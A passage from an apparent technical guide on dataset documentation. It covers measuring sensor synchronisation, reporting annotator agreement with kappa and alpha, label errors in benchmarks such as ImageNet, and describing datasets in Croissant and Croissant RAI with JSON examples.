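Researchers can measure how much poor synchronisation harms performance by deliberately shifting streams. *ColloSSL* (2022), which presents a method that learns to recognise activities from sensors on several parts of the body, shifted the sensors' recordings by up to three seconds. The scores below are averages over the activities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shift | Waist sensor as reference | Shin sensor as reference |
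|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 0.01 s | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| 0.1 s | 0.800 | 0.809 |
| 0.5 s | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| 0.75 s | 0.811 | 0.807 |
| 1.5 s | 0.805 | 0.813 |
| 2.25 s | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| 3 s | 0.812 | 0.815 |

The shifts made little difference, changing the scores by about 0.01 at most. The best score in each column came with the largest shift, probably by chance. The researchers suggest that the model learned to ignore moderate errors and that people tend to continue an activity for a while. Someone who is walking now was probably walking three seconds ago, so the label still fits.

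A grip may last only one second, and a shift of three seconds would pair it with a different action. PULSE includes tasks on this scale, such as predicting whether the hand will touch something within a particular half-second. An error of 180 ms is more than a third of that window. The *ColloSSL* figures are therefore good evidence that activities like walking tolerate misalignment, but not that gripping does.

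Buschjäger, Frichert and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Diagnosing Temporal Misalignment in Multichannel Time-Series Classification via Minimum Description Length*. They built an artificial dataset in which the label depended on the relative timing of two signals, and another in which it did not. Misalignment caused severe problems in the first but was harmless in the second. They also shifted groups of sensors in nine real datasets, including recordings of physical activity and brain signals, and compared the effect on four models.

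Their main contribution is a way to look for misalignment without labels or a correctly aligned example. They shift the recordings from one group of sensors by various delays and calculate how many bits a simple code needs to describe them, given the other sensors' data. The more the groups have in common at a given delay, the fewer bits the code needs. In four well-known datasets (FordChallenge, Opportunity, PAMAP2 and UCIActivity), the groups consistently matched best at a nonzero delay, so the original recordings may have been misaligned.

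Buschjäger and colleagues call these offsets potential, since repetitive movement or noise can also produce a best match at the wrong delay. Still, the result for PAMAP2 is notable because Liang and colleagues list that dataset as hardware-synchronised in their comparison. A feature table lists the equipment a team used, but checking whether it worked requires a measurement.

### What to report, and where

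A useful report gives the synchronisation method, the offset remaining after correction and how much it varied, any lost readings, and any sessions the team excluded. *HumanCOIN* (2026), which describes a 12,500-hour dataset of people handling objects, comes close to this. It gives the offset, spread, 95th percentile, maximum and drift for each stream. These figures come from comparing six cues in each audited episode, such as the start of an instruction, with the nearest reading in every stream.

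The audit compares the spread with the interval between readings. A cue falls at a random point between two readings, so even with perfect clocks the nearest reading can be up to half an interval before or after it. The middle half of the time differences between cues and their nearest readings then spans half an interval. For brain signals with 250 readings a second, that is 2 ms, and the audit found 2.22 ms. For eye tracking at 200 readings a second, it is 2.5 ms, and the audit found 2.29 ms. Both spreads are about as small as the sampling rate allows.

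If this measure uses only the recorded time stamps, the audit would detect gaps and irregular sampling but miss a constant offset, because a stream whose stamps were all 180 ms late would still have a reading close to every cue. A stronger test uses an event that both sensors physically register, such as a clap. In *A Modular Approach for Synchronized Wireless Multimodal Multisensor Data Acquisition* (2020), researchers staged such events because people disagree about when a real social event begins, and they tested with the same set-up that they used to record social gatherings.

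Looking at plots is less reliable, because small shifts are hard to see. On a plot that covers one minute, a shift of 180 ms takes up only 0.3% of the width. *HARMES* (2026), which presents a dataset of activities recorded with wearable sensors, describes its synchronisation as "near-perfect" on the basis of plots. The plots did reveal two sensor failures that affected 40 activity recordings.

For the recorded set, a good answer, again with invented details, might be:

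> "The camera and the wrist sensor have separate clocks. Each volunteer clapped in front of the camera at the start, after 30 minutes and at the end. We aligned the recordings using the first and last claps, and checked the result against the middle one. Over 40 sessions, the median offset at the middle clap was 4 ms. Half of the sessions had offsets between −8 and 13 ms, and the largest offset was 38 ms. The sensor lost readings in 36 of the 2,000 clips, and we left these as gaps. We excluded no sessions."

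A reader can see from this that the data are suitable for studying grips that last a second, but not a 35 ms difference in timing between muscle activity and movement. The remark about gaps is also important, because if a program deletes ten lost readings and closes up the rows, every later reading will appear 100 ms too early.

None of the datasheet's 57 questions mentions clocks. The best place to describe synchronisation is the collection question about the instruments and how the dataset's makers validated them. The alignment itself also belongs under preprocessing, and the lost readings under missing information.

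Croissant RAI has no field specifically for synchronisation either. The fields "dataCollection" and "dataPreprocessingProtocol" can describe the method, "dataCollectionMissingData" can record the lost readings, and "dataLimitations" can include a warning about the remaining error. All of these hold ordinary text, so software can display the text but can't easily compare offsets between datasets. In version 1.1, the alignment can be listed as a processing step in the provenance record, though this is not a dedicated field for an error in milliseconds.

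A team can get round this by including the offsets in the dataset, as a table with one row per session that gives the offset at the middle clap and the number of lost readings. Croissant can describe the table's columns like those of any other file, so a program could skip every session with an error above 20 ms.

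## Labelling data and reporting how reliable the labels are

Annotators label the video in the recorded set, and the alignment between the two clocks determines which of the wrist sensor's readings get each label. Even with perfect alignment, two people may choose different labels for the same two-second clip, or both may choose the wrong one. A team can measure how often its annotators disagree, but it needs a separate check to find the mistakes they share.

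### Guidelines and a pilot

Labelling starts with written guidelines that define each label and give rules for doubtful cases. For "gripping", annotators need to know how to label a flat palm pushing a door, a finger hooked through a cup's handle, or a hand that closes in the last half-second of a clip. The recorded set's guidelines might define a grip as holding an object so that it moves with the hand, and require a grip of at least one second for the label "gripping". They should also let annotators flag clips in which the hand is out of view, because otherwise people will guess.

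The annotators then try out the guidelines on perhaps 100 clips, compare their answers and rewrite the rules that caused trouble. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe how much the guidelines can change at this stage and later. They relabelled 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used since 2012 to compare image-recognition programs. They had studied its faults and expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but the seven annotators kept finding cases that the rules didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. At first the annotators marked every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so the researchers told them to mark only objects that stand out at first sight.

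Labels made before such a change follow a different definition from those made after it. Volkov's team therefore began a second pass over the images with the final guidelines. For the recorded set, discarding the pilot labels and labelling those clips again would be enough.

### Labelling each clip twice

At least two annotators should label each clip without seeing each other's answers. Suggestions from a program save time, but they can push annotators towards the same answer, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate. Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators such suggestions and list this as a possible source of bias. A team can avoid the problem by hiding the suggestions until each annotator has chosen a label. It can also mix in a few clips with known answers to catch lapses of attention.

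At ten seconds a clip, each annotator needs about five and a half hours to label the recorded set's 2,000 clips. One person would need 278 hours to label the scraped set's 100,000 clips. But two people could each label the same random sample of 1,000 scraped clips in under three hours, which is enough to estimate how often people agree on such clips.

### Cohen's kappa

These are the recorded set's results, again with invented numbers:

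| | B: "gripping" | B: "not gripping" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "gripping" | 900 | 180 | 1,080 |
| A: "not gripping" | 120 | 800 | 920 |
| Total | 1,020 | 980 | 2,000 |

The annotators agreed on 1,700 of the 2,000 clips, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would have happened by chance. Annotator A chose "gripping" for 54% of the clips and annotator B for 51%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on this share of the clips:

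0.54 × 0.51 + 0.46 × 0.49 = 0.50

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. In *Metric Hub*, a library of 60 measures of data quality for medical AI, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has established thresholds for good and bad values. They doubt that fixed thresholds are possible, because the effect of a fault in the data depends on what the data is used for.

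The table shows the direction of the disagreements, which kappa does not. A chose "gripping" on 180 clips where B did not, and B chose it on 120 where A did not, so A is slightly more likely to use the label. If the numbers were 290 and 10, the two would probably be reading the definition differently, and better guidelines might help.

Kappa can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose both annotators had said "gripping" on 1,650 clips and "not gripping" on 50, and had disagreed on 150 in each direction. They would still agree on 85% of the clips, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa only 0.17. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.82 for the same clips. For the recorded set's actual table, both coefficients are 0.70.

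The best solution is to publish the whole table, because neither number is enough on its own. The two annotators agreed on only 50 of the 350 clips that at least one of them called "not gripping", so anyone who needs clips without a grip has good reason to worry about a kappa of 0.17.

SOPHIAS, the collection of student talks, shows the opposite danger. *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* uses a version of Gwet's coefficient for the marks that teachers and students gave the talks, because most marks fell at one end of the scale. For the 19 master's students, the coefficient between teachers' and classmates' marks was 0.49, which the paper calls moderate agreement. But the correlation between the same marks was −0.44, so students whom teachers marked higher tended to get lower marks from classmates. With only 19 students, that correlation could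 be due to chance, but the coefficient still doesn't show that teachers and classmates agreed about which talks were better.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label all the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more annotators, with gaps where some people skipped some items, and with ratings on a scale. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

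alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For the recorded set, alpha is 1 − 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.70, the same as kappa. The two differ more when the labels have an order. If people rate the firmness of a grip from 1 to 5, alpha can treat 4 and 5 as a small disagreement and 1 and 5 as a large one, while basic kappa counts both equally. Jiang and colleagues use kappa for yes/no items and alpha for ordered ratings in CUHK-X, their dataset of everyday actions.

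### Settling disagreements and checking the result

The recorded set's annotators first review the 300 clips they labelled differently. In 100 cases, one of them had pressed the wrong key or missed part of the clip, and corrects the label. A third person decides the other 200 without knowing who chose which label.

The team's datasheet mentions only those 200 disagreements, which would mean 90% agreement and a kappa of about 0.80. This makes the labelling look more reliable than it was. Teams should calculate agreement from the labels annotators gave before any discussion, so the datasheet should report 300 disagreements and a kappa of 0.70.

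With three or more annotators, a team can take the majority's label. Volkov and colleagues warn that this reduces random errors but leaves the mistakes that most annotators share. They cite earlier research on telling very similar categories apart, in which one expert's label beat the average of ten labels from paid online workers.

The last step is to check a random sample of the final labels. The sample has to include clips on which the annotators agreed, because nobody has questioned those 1,700 labels in the recorded set. The checker should be someone new who has more information than the annotators had, such as the seconds before and after the clip. If the checker finds 6 errors in 200 clips, the estimated error rate is 3%, and the true rate is probably between about 1% and 6%.

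High agreement doesn't make this check unnecessary. If the guidelines wrongly counted a hand resting on a cup as a grip, two careful annotators would agree and both be wrong. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" actually showed a sidewinder. The two species look nearly identical to non-experts, so ten ordinary annotators could easily have agreed on the wrong one. Volkov's team settled the question with a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

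### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Researchers usually compare programs by their scores on a shared test set, a collection of labelled examples that the programs did not train on. If a label is wrong, a program that gives the right answer loses a point.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a program to flag examples with doubtful-looking labels, then showed flagged examples to five online workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this measure, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches).

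For ImageNet the rate was about 6%, but that counted only errors in images the program had flagged. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Much of the difference depends on what counts as an error. About 9% of the unflagged images had a correct label but could also have been given another, and a different label was clearly right for only 3%.

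Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image-recognition programs and found that correcting the labels left their ranking almost unchanged overall but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large program, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that larger programs had learned to reproduce the systematic mistakes in the labels. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose from about 3% to 9%.

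Part of this reversal may come from how the labels were corrected. Each of these images was given a label that a program had proposed, and for ImageNet that program was ResNet-50. Programs that make predictions similar to ResNet-50's therefore had an advantage, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

Volkov and colleagues' new labels are a better test because people examined every image, not only the flagged ones. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from ten programs. "Supervised" programs learned from labelled images, "image and caption" programs learned from images paired with text, and the other three are language models that accept images.

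| Program | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33 | 91.38 | 1 → 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82 | 90.52 | 2 → 2 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07 | 88.23 | 3 → 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image and caption | 86.74 | 88.99 | 4 → 3 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49 | 87.69 | 5 → 7 |
| SigLIP2 | Image and caption | 85.82 | 88.43 | 6 → 4 |
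| SigLIP | Image and caption | 84.87 | 87.86 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | 8 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | 9 → 9 |
| Gemma 4 | Language model | 69.48 | 74.87 | 10 → 10 |

Only four of the 45 pairs of programs changed order, and in each a supervised program lost its lead over an image-and-caption one. The language models' scores rose by 5 to 6 points, while the leader gained almost nothing. Part of the increase comes from more generous scoring, which now gives a program a point for naming any of an image's correct labels. In general, the programs that had learned from ImageNet-style labels gained least from better ones, which supports Northcutt and colleagues' explanation. On the 2,763 images with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 36%. However, the annotators had seen suggestions from image-and-caption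 programs and language models, which may have biased the new labels in favour of those types of program.

Label errors are more common in test sets of difficult images, because researchers who collect images that programs seem to get wrong also collect images that programs got right but that were mislabelled. Volkov and colleagues estimated label error rates from images on which two very different programs agreed. Their estimate was 14.8% for ImageNet-A, which collects images that programs tend to misclassify, and 2.6% for the same classes in ImageNet.

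*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured what this does to scores on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, another set of difficult images. The best of 103 programs rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the researchers also accepted the new labels. About half of its apparent mistakes had been on images with no correct label among the accepted answers. But this scoring still gave points for wrong original labels. When the researchers stopped accepting those, the same program rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the undeserved points it lost nearly offset the points it gained. The rankings before and after correction were similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.90. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0.90 means that about one pair of programs in twenty changed order.

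*RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a test of whether programs report objects that aren't in a picture, and also found that ranks changed less than scores. With the new labels, the number of correct "yes" answers fell significantly, but the rankings for precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of the objects present that a program finds) stayed roughly the same.

Correcting labels may matter more in other fields. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites research by Jin and colleagues, which found that annotation errors distorted both the scores and the rankings in tests of programs that turn questions into database queries.

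A few per cent of wrong labels in a test set usually won't affect the choice between two programs if one scores far higher. They can change which one scores higher if the programs are within a point or two of each other, were trained in different ways, or were tested on hard cases. Wrong labels in training data cause separate problems, partly by lowering the effective sample size.

### Disagreement as an error and as information

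A team that settles every disagreement ends up with one label per item and, often, no record that anyone disagreed. A single label is useful because many disagreements are slips, like the 100 wrong keys and missed moments in the recorded set, and keeping them would only add noise. A test also needs an answer to mark against. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) treats ambiguous questions as a flaw alongside wrong answers, since a program can choose a reasonable reading and still be marked wrong.

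The argument for keeping disagreement is strongest when the label is a judgment, such as whether a remark is offensive. DICES, a dataset for evaluating the safety of chatbots, treats disagreement among raters as a result. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) uses part of it as an example. In that part, 104 raters each used 16 safety criteria to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters were 57 women and 47 men, from three generations and five ethnic groups. With so many ratings, a researcher can compare groups instead of averaging over them.

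In an invented example, 20 of 23 Black raters and 31 of the other 81 raters call a conversation unsafe. That is 51 of 104, so a majority vote labels the conversation safe. A chatbot trained on that label would learn that such replies are acceptable. Only the individual ratings would show that most of the Black raters objected.

Even when a dataset keeps all its ratings, its creators must decide what counts as an error. The DICES team recruited 123 raters and dropped 19 for poor work, some because they had finished suspiciously quickly and some because they had given every conversation the same label. Finishing too quickly is good evidence of carelessness, but identical labels are weaker evidence, because all the conversations came from attempts to provoke the chatbot and a strict rater might honestly find them all unsafe. Dropping such a rater could remove the kind of dissent the dataset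 is meant to preserve, so a user would want to know how many of the 19 were dropped for each reason.

According to the specification, the few demographic categories, which include only two regions, limit what researchers can learn about differences between groups. Few teams can pay 104 people to label each item, and with only two annotators, researchers can't tell a mistake from a considered view.

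Teams can publish both the individual labels and a final one. DICES includes the raters' answers, combined ratings and an expert's judgment of each conversation. The recorded set's team does the same on a smaller scale by releasing all its labels. A final label makes sense for that set because whether a hand is holding a cup is mostly a matter of fact. But many of the 200 hard cases probably show a grip just beginning or ending. Someone studying those moments would want to find them, while someone who wants only clear examples could leave them out.

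### What Croissant RAI asks about labelling

Croissant RAI has six fields on labelling. According to Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, such details help people assess the labels and repeat the process. The table gives possible entries for the recorded set:

| Field | What the makers describe | Possible entry |
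|---|---|---|
| "dataAnnotationProtocol" | The task, the kind of people who did it, and how they worked | "Two trained annotators labelled each clip separately. A clip counts as gripping if the grip lasts at least one second." |
| "dataAnnotationPlatform" | The software or service for collecting labels | "A video-labelling program on the laboratory's own computers" |
| "annotationsPerItem" | The number of human labels per item | "2, and a third for 200 clips" |
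| "annotatorDemographics" | Who the annotators were | "Two research assistants, aged 24 and 31, both right-handed" |
| "dataAnnotationAnalysis" | How individual labels became final ones, and any patterns in the disagreements | "The annotators differed on 300 clips (kappa 0.70). They corrected 100 slips, and a third person decided the rest." |
| "machineAnnotationTools" | Programs that helped with labelling | "None" |

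Croissant has no field specifically for an agreement figure. Its labelling entries are ordinary text, even for the number of labels per item, which the DICES example gives as a phrase. A program therefore can't reliably pick out the datasets with a kappa above 0.70. If a dataset's makers publish every annotator's labels as a table, anyone can calculate agreement.

### Two datasets without an agreement figure

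Even recent, carefully made datasets often lack an agreement figure. For CUHK-X, Jiang and colleagues used language models to help write descriptions of scenes before recording anything, and four people checked the descriptions for mistakes, such as a cup filling before anyone pours. Volunteers then acted out the scenes, and annotators marked the individual actions in the video. The researchers give no agreement figure because the final annotations are consensus labels, made after the annotators had settled their differences, so agreement calculated from them would be meaningless.

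That is true of the final labels, but a team can calculate agreement from the labels people gave before discussion, if it has kept them. Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting this in future releases. They also plan to have two people label a separate portion of the data, and to publish their rules for settling disagreements.

In SOPHIAS, a research assistant noted behaviour such as nervous movements and eye contact while the students were speaking. One trained annotator later corrected the times and added new labels from the videos, following written guidelines. Because only one person refined the labels, the researchers could not calculate agreement between annotators. They advise anyone using the labels for consequential decisions to have at least two trained people relabel a representative part of the videos. This leaves each of these users to repeat the same work.

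The gap also affects people who want to assess a dataset later. Becker and colleagues tried their measures on PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 heart recordings, but could not measure how noisy the diagnostic labels were because many recordings had only one annotator. A second person can still label a sample years later if the original recordings and guidelines survive.

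## Describing a dataset in Croissant

The recorded set's team now has a datasheet, a table of clock offsets and a table of labels. A person can work out how to use these, but software needs a specification of which files to download, which column holds the labels and which row of the table belongs to which video. A Croissant description provides this in one text file.

### JSON-LD and schema.org

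Croissant descriptions are written in JSON-LD. JSON is a common way to write data as names and values, such as "name": "Hand grips of 40 people". JSON-LD adds an opening block, the context, which links each name to a definition on the web. In a Croissant file, the context links "name", "license" and "creator" to schema.org, and Croissant's own terms, such as "recordSet", to definitions that MLCommons maintains. A search engine that supports schema.org but not Croissant can therefore still read a dataset's name and licence if the publisher embeds the description in the dataset's web page.

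Akhtar and colleagues divide the format into four layers: general information about the dataset, a description of its files, the structure of their contents, and the meaning of those contents for machine learning, such as which field is the label. The team can write the description in the same order.

### General information

MLCommons requires ten fields at the level of the whole dataset:

| Field | Possible entry for the recorded set |
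|---|---|
| "@context" | The standard context from the specification's appendix |
| "@type" | "sc:Dataset", which is schema.org's term |
| "conformsTo" | The address that stands for Croissant 1.1 |
| "name" | "Hand grips of 40 people" |
| "description" | "2,000 two-second video clips with wrist-sensor readings, 50 from each of 40 people, labelled gripping or not gripping" |
| "url" | The address of the dataset's web page |
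| "license" | The address of the Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use |
| "creator" | The laboratory, and the people who did the work |
| "datePublished" | "2026-12-01" |
| "distribution" | The list of files |

The specification recommends another eight fields: keywords, the version, the publisher, the language, the dates the dataset was created and last changed, the address of any other page about it, and a licence for the description itself. The last one appears as "sdLicence" in the specification's list of fields, but the schema.org spelling is "sdLicense". A citation is optional.

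The publisher field causes the most confusion. When raters checked publisher entries for *CroissantMiner*, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict (a Gwet's AC of −0.09). Some took the publisher to be the site that hosts the data, some the conference or journal, and some the authors' employer. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the field's definition rather than to the raters.

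### Files

The next layer lists the files. A "FileObject" is a single file, and a "FileSet" is a group of similar files, such as all the videos in an archive. If the team puts the clips in one archive and the labels in a table, the list could look like this, with shortened addresses and no checksums:

```json
"distribution": [
  {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "clips.zip",
    "contentUrl": "clips.zip",
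    "encodingFormat": "application/zip"
  },
  {
    "@type": "cr:FileSet",
    "@id": "clip-files",
    "containedIn": { "@id": "clips.zip" },
    "encodingFormat": "video/mp4",
    "includes": "*.mp4"
  },
  {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "labels.csv",
    "contentUrl": "labels.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv"
  }
]
```

The "@id" gives each item a name that other parts of the description can refer to. The pattern "*.mp4" selects every video in the archive, so the team doesn't have to list 2,000 file names. An "excludes" pattern could leave some of them out.

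### Records and fields

A "RecordSet" describes what is inside the files as a series of records with the same fields, like the rows and columns of a table. In the recorded set, one record could be one clip, with its file name, its video and its label:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "clips",
  "key": { "@id": "clips/file" },
  "field": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "clips/file",
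      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "source": {
        "fileSet": { "@id": "clip-files" },
        "extract": { "fileProperty": "filename" }
      },
      "references": { "@id": "labels/file" }
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "clips/video",
      "dataType": "sc:VideoObject",
      "source": {
        "fileSet": { "@id": "clip-files" },
        "extract": { "fileProperty": "content" }
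      }
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "clips/label",
      "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "labels.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "final" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Each field has a data type and a source. The "references" line connects the two files. The name of a video, such as "p07_c23.mp4", has to appear in the field "labels/file", which belongs to a second record set that describes the label table. Software can then match each video to its label without dataset-specific code. The sensor readings and the table of clock offsets need their own record sets.

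Record sets are not among the ten required fields, so a description that only lists files can be valid. A program could do little with such a description except download the files.

### Splits and labels

The data type "cr:Label" marks the value a program should learn to predict. Without it, software could not tell the column "final" from any other column of text.

To recommend a split, the team writes a record set with two rows, "train" and "test", and links each to Croissant's standard term for that kind of split. A field in "clips" then assigns every clip to one of the two. A program that needs only the test data can work out which files to fetch. In MLCommons' example for COCO, a collection of photographs, the program downloads the validation archive but not the other two. The team's recordings are all in one archive, so a user who wanted only the test data would still have to download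 everything. Separate archives for the 30 training volunteers and the 10 test volunteers would avoid this.

The split field records which clips belong to which part, but not why. A user who ignores it and divides the clips at random won't learn from the structure that clips of the same person should stay together, so the team has to explain this in words. MLCommons describes splits, labels and the other machine-learning features as experimental, so they may change.

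### Versions, checksums and data that keep changing

MLCommons recommends three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0, a convention from software. The first number goes up after a change that breaks existing uses, the second after a compatible addition, and the third after a small repair. If the team adds five volunteers and leaves the old clips unchanged, version 1.1.0 is reasonable. If it corrects 12 labels, anyone who repeats an earlier experiment may get a different result, so 2.0.0 is the safer choice.

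Checksums can reveal that a file has changed even if the team forgets to update the version number. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Croissant uses SHA-256, which gives 64 digits. A user's software calculates the checksum of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the description. A match shows that this is the file the team described, but not that its contents are correct.

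MLCommons has a separate rule for datasets that keep growing. The publisher sets the field "isLiveDataset" to true and leaves out the checksum of any file that will still change. MLCommons gives the example of share prices with one file per year. In 2023, the files for 2000 to 2022 have checksums, and the 2023 file has none until the year is over. Adding new prices to the 2023 file doesn't change the version number, but correcting the 2015 file does, because it changes past data. If the publisher instead writes one file per day and never changes it afterward, every file can have a checksum. Users who want to repeat an experiment on a live dataset have to filter the data by date.

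If the collection continued, the scraped set's collector could follow this rule by publishing a new archive each month instead of overwriting a single one. Users could then return to an earlier state of the data.

### Provenance in version 1.1

The main additions in version 1.1, dated 29 January 2026, are provenance, terms of use and links to outside vocabularies.

For provenance, MLCommons recommends PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. PROV-O has terms for things such as files, for activities such as a recording session, and for agents, which can be people, organisations or programs. The maker of a dataset can attach these terms at four levels:

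| Level | Recorded set | Scraped set |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Recording sessions, with the first and last date | A web crawl, with its date |
| File | The clip archive comes from the full recordings | The archive comes from a list of web addresses |
| Field | The team's procedure for settling disagreements produced the final labels | A program, with its name and version, produced the labels |
| Single value | The annotator who chose each label | The page that each clip came from |

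The last level is the most useful for judging quality. Suppose the team also publishes a table with one row per individual label: 2,000 from each of the two annotators and 200 from the third person, or 4,200 rows. An "annotation" in Croissant is a field that adds information to another field, and here it can connect each label to the person who chose it:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "votes/label",
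  "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "votes.csv" },
    "extract": { "column": "label" }
  },
  "annotation": {
    "@type": "cr:Field",
    "@id": "votes/label/annotator",
    "dataType": ["sc:Text", "prov:Person"],
    "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasAttributedTo",
    "source": {
      "fileObject": { "@id": "votes.csv" },
      "extract": { "column": "annotator" }
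    }
  }
}
```

The line with "prov:wasAttributedTo" gives the column a standard meaning, so software can interpret it whether the heading is "annotator", "rater_id" or something else. A program could find the matching column in any dataset that uses the same term and calculate the agreement between annotators. MLCommons' example also includes each annotator's age and gender.

For the scraped set, the address of the page each clip came from would help even more, because a user could look for clips from the same video. The collector can supply these addresses only if someone saved them during the crawl.

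### Terms of use in version 1.1

The required licence field typically holds the address of a legal document, which software can recognise but not interpret. Version 1.1 can also express conditions of use as codes. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), common in health research, has a code for each type of permission or restriction, such as "General Research Use" or non-commercial use only. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), another W3C standard, combines such codes into rules, such as one that allows research on a single disease but prohibits commercial use.

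If the volunteers in the recorded dataset agreed only to non-commercial research, the team can add the codes for non-commercial use and research use to the dataset's Croissant metadata. A company's program for gathering training data could then skip it automatically.

With these additions, Croissant can state conditions for using a dataset, but only the software or person using the data can follow them. The specification also leaves users of a Croissant file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies. MLCommons therefore overstates Croissant's role when it calls it an "active enforcer" of data governance.

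The codes can also be wrong. MLCommons describes its first ODRL sample as a permission for general research, but the code in the sample is for health, medical or biomedical use. A program would therefore apply a narrower condition than someone who read only the description would expect.

### Links to outside vocabularies

The mechanism that connects Croissant to PROV-O and DUO works with any published vocabulary. If a table of the recorded set has a column for the object in the volunteer's hand, the team can fill it with identifiers from Wikidata, a public database of concepts, instead of words like "cup". Software could then match these clips with those in a Japanese dataset that uses the same identifiers.

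Statistics can be added the same way. One of MLCommons' examples attaches a count of 1,450 people to a table and a mean of 42.51 to its age column, and links each number to an outside definition of "count" or "mean". Croissant doesn't require a sample size, but the recorded set's team could give its 2,000 clips and 40 people this way. It could also add the kappa of 0.70 if it found a vocabulary that defines kappa, but only software that supports that vocabulary could use the number.

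Version 1.1 can also describe arrays with several dimensions. If the wrist sensor measures three axes, the readings for a two-second clip form an array of 200 by 3, which can now be a single field.

### Croissant RAI

Croissant RAI has its own version number. Version 1.0, dated 6 March 2024, still appears to be the latest. MIT-LCP, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the tool Croissant Baker. The tool's guide to these fields, *RAI Metadata*, still used version 1.0 in late November 2026 and mentions no successor. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write Croissant 1.1, reports that work in the RAI group continues.

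The extension has 20 fields. The team has already filled in the six that cover labelling. Six more cover collection and preprocessing, four cover compliance (such as personal information and the maintenance plan), and four cover uses, limitations, biases and social impact. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, now requires RAI metadata with every dataset submitted to its evaluations and datasets track.

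Of the 20 fields, 19 hold ordinary text and one, "dataCollectionTimeframe", holds dates. For "dataCollectionType", MLCommons recommends a list of values, such as "Experiments", which fits the recorded set, and "Web Scraping", which fits the scraped set. A program could filter datasets by these values, but they are optional. In MLCommons' own sample for a set of satellite images of burnt land, the entry describes the dataset's contents instead of how they were collected. It reads "The dataset comprises 804 512x512 scenes", followed by a note on the number of bands in each image.

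Field names can also differ from those in the specification. According to MIT-LCP, the standard Croissant software for Python writes "dataCollectionTimeFrame", with a capital F, and "dataDataManipulationProtocol", with a doubled "data". A search for the specified names could miss both.

### Ways to make the file

The easiest way to describe a dataset in Croissant is to upload it to a platform that generates the description, such as Hugging Face, Kaggle or OpenML. On Hugging Face, a program can fetch a dataset's description from an address that ends in the dataset's name and the word "croissant". MLCommons also lists Dataverse and CKAN, which institutions use to run their own data repositories, as supporting the format. CKAN can generate descriptions that include column names and types, using an extension that the Open Data Institute helped develop.

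These automatic descriptions vary in quality. For *Croissant Baker*, researchers uploaded seven open datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the descriptions each platform generated. For a sample of intensive-care records in 31 tables, Hugging Face's description listed no columns. Kaggle's listed 391, but gave the type "date" to four that contain minutes since admission. In another hospital dataset, Kaggle marked many numerical patient identifiers as text. Neither platform filled in the licence or the publication date automatically, though MLCommons requires both. The researchers were testing their own competing tool on datasets they had chosen, so the comparison is not neutral, but these errors are specific and easy to check.

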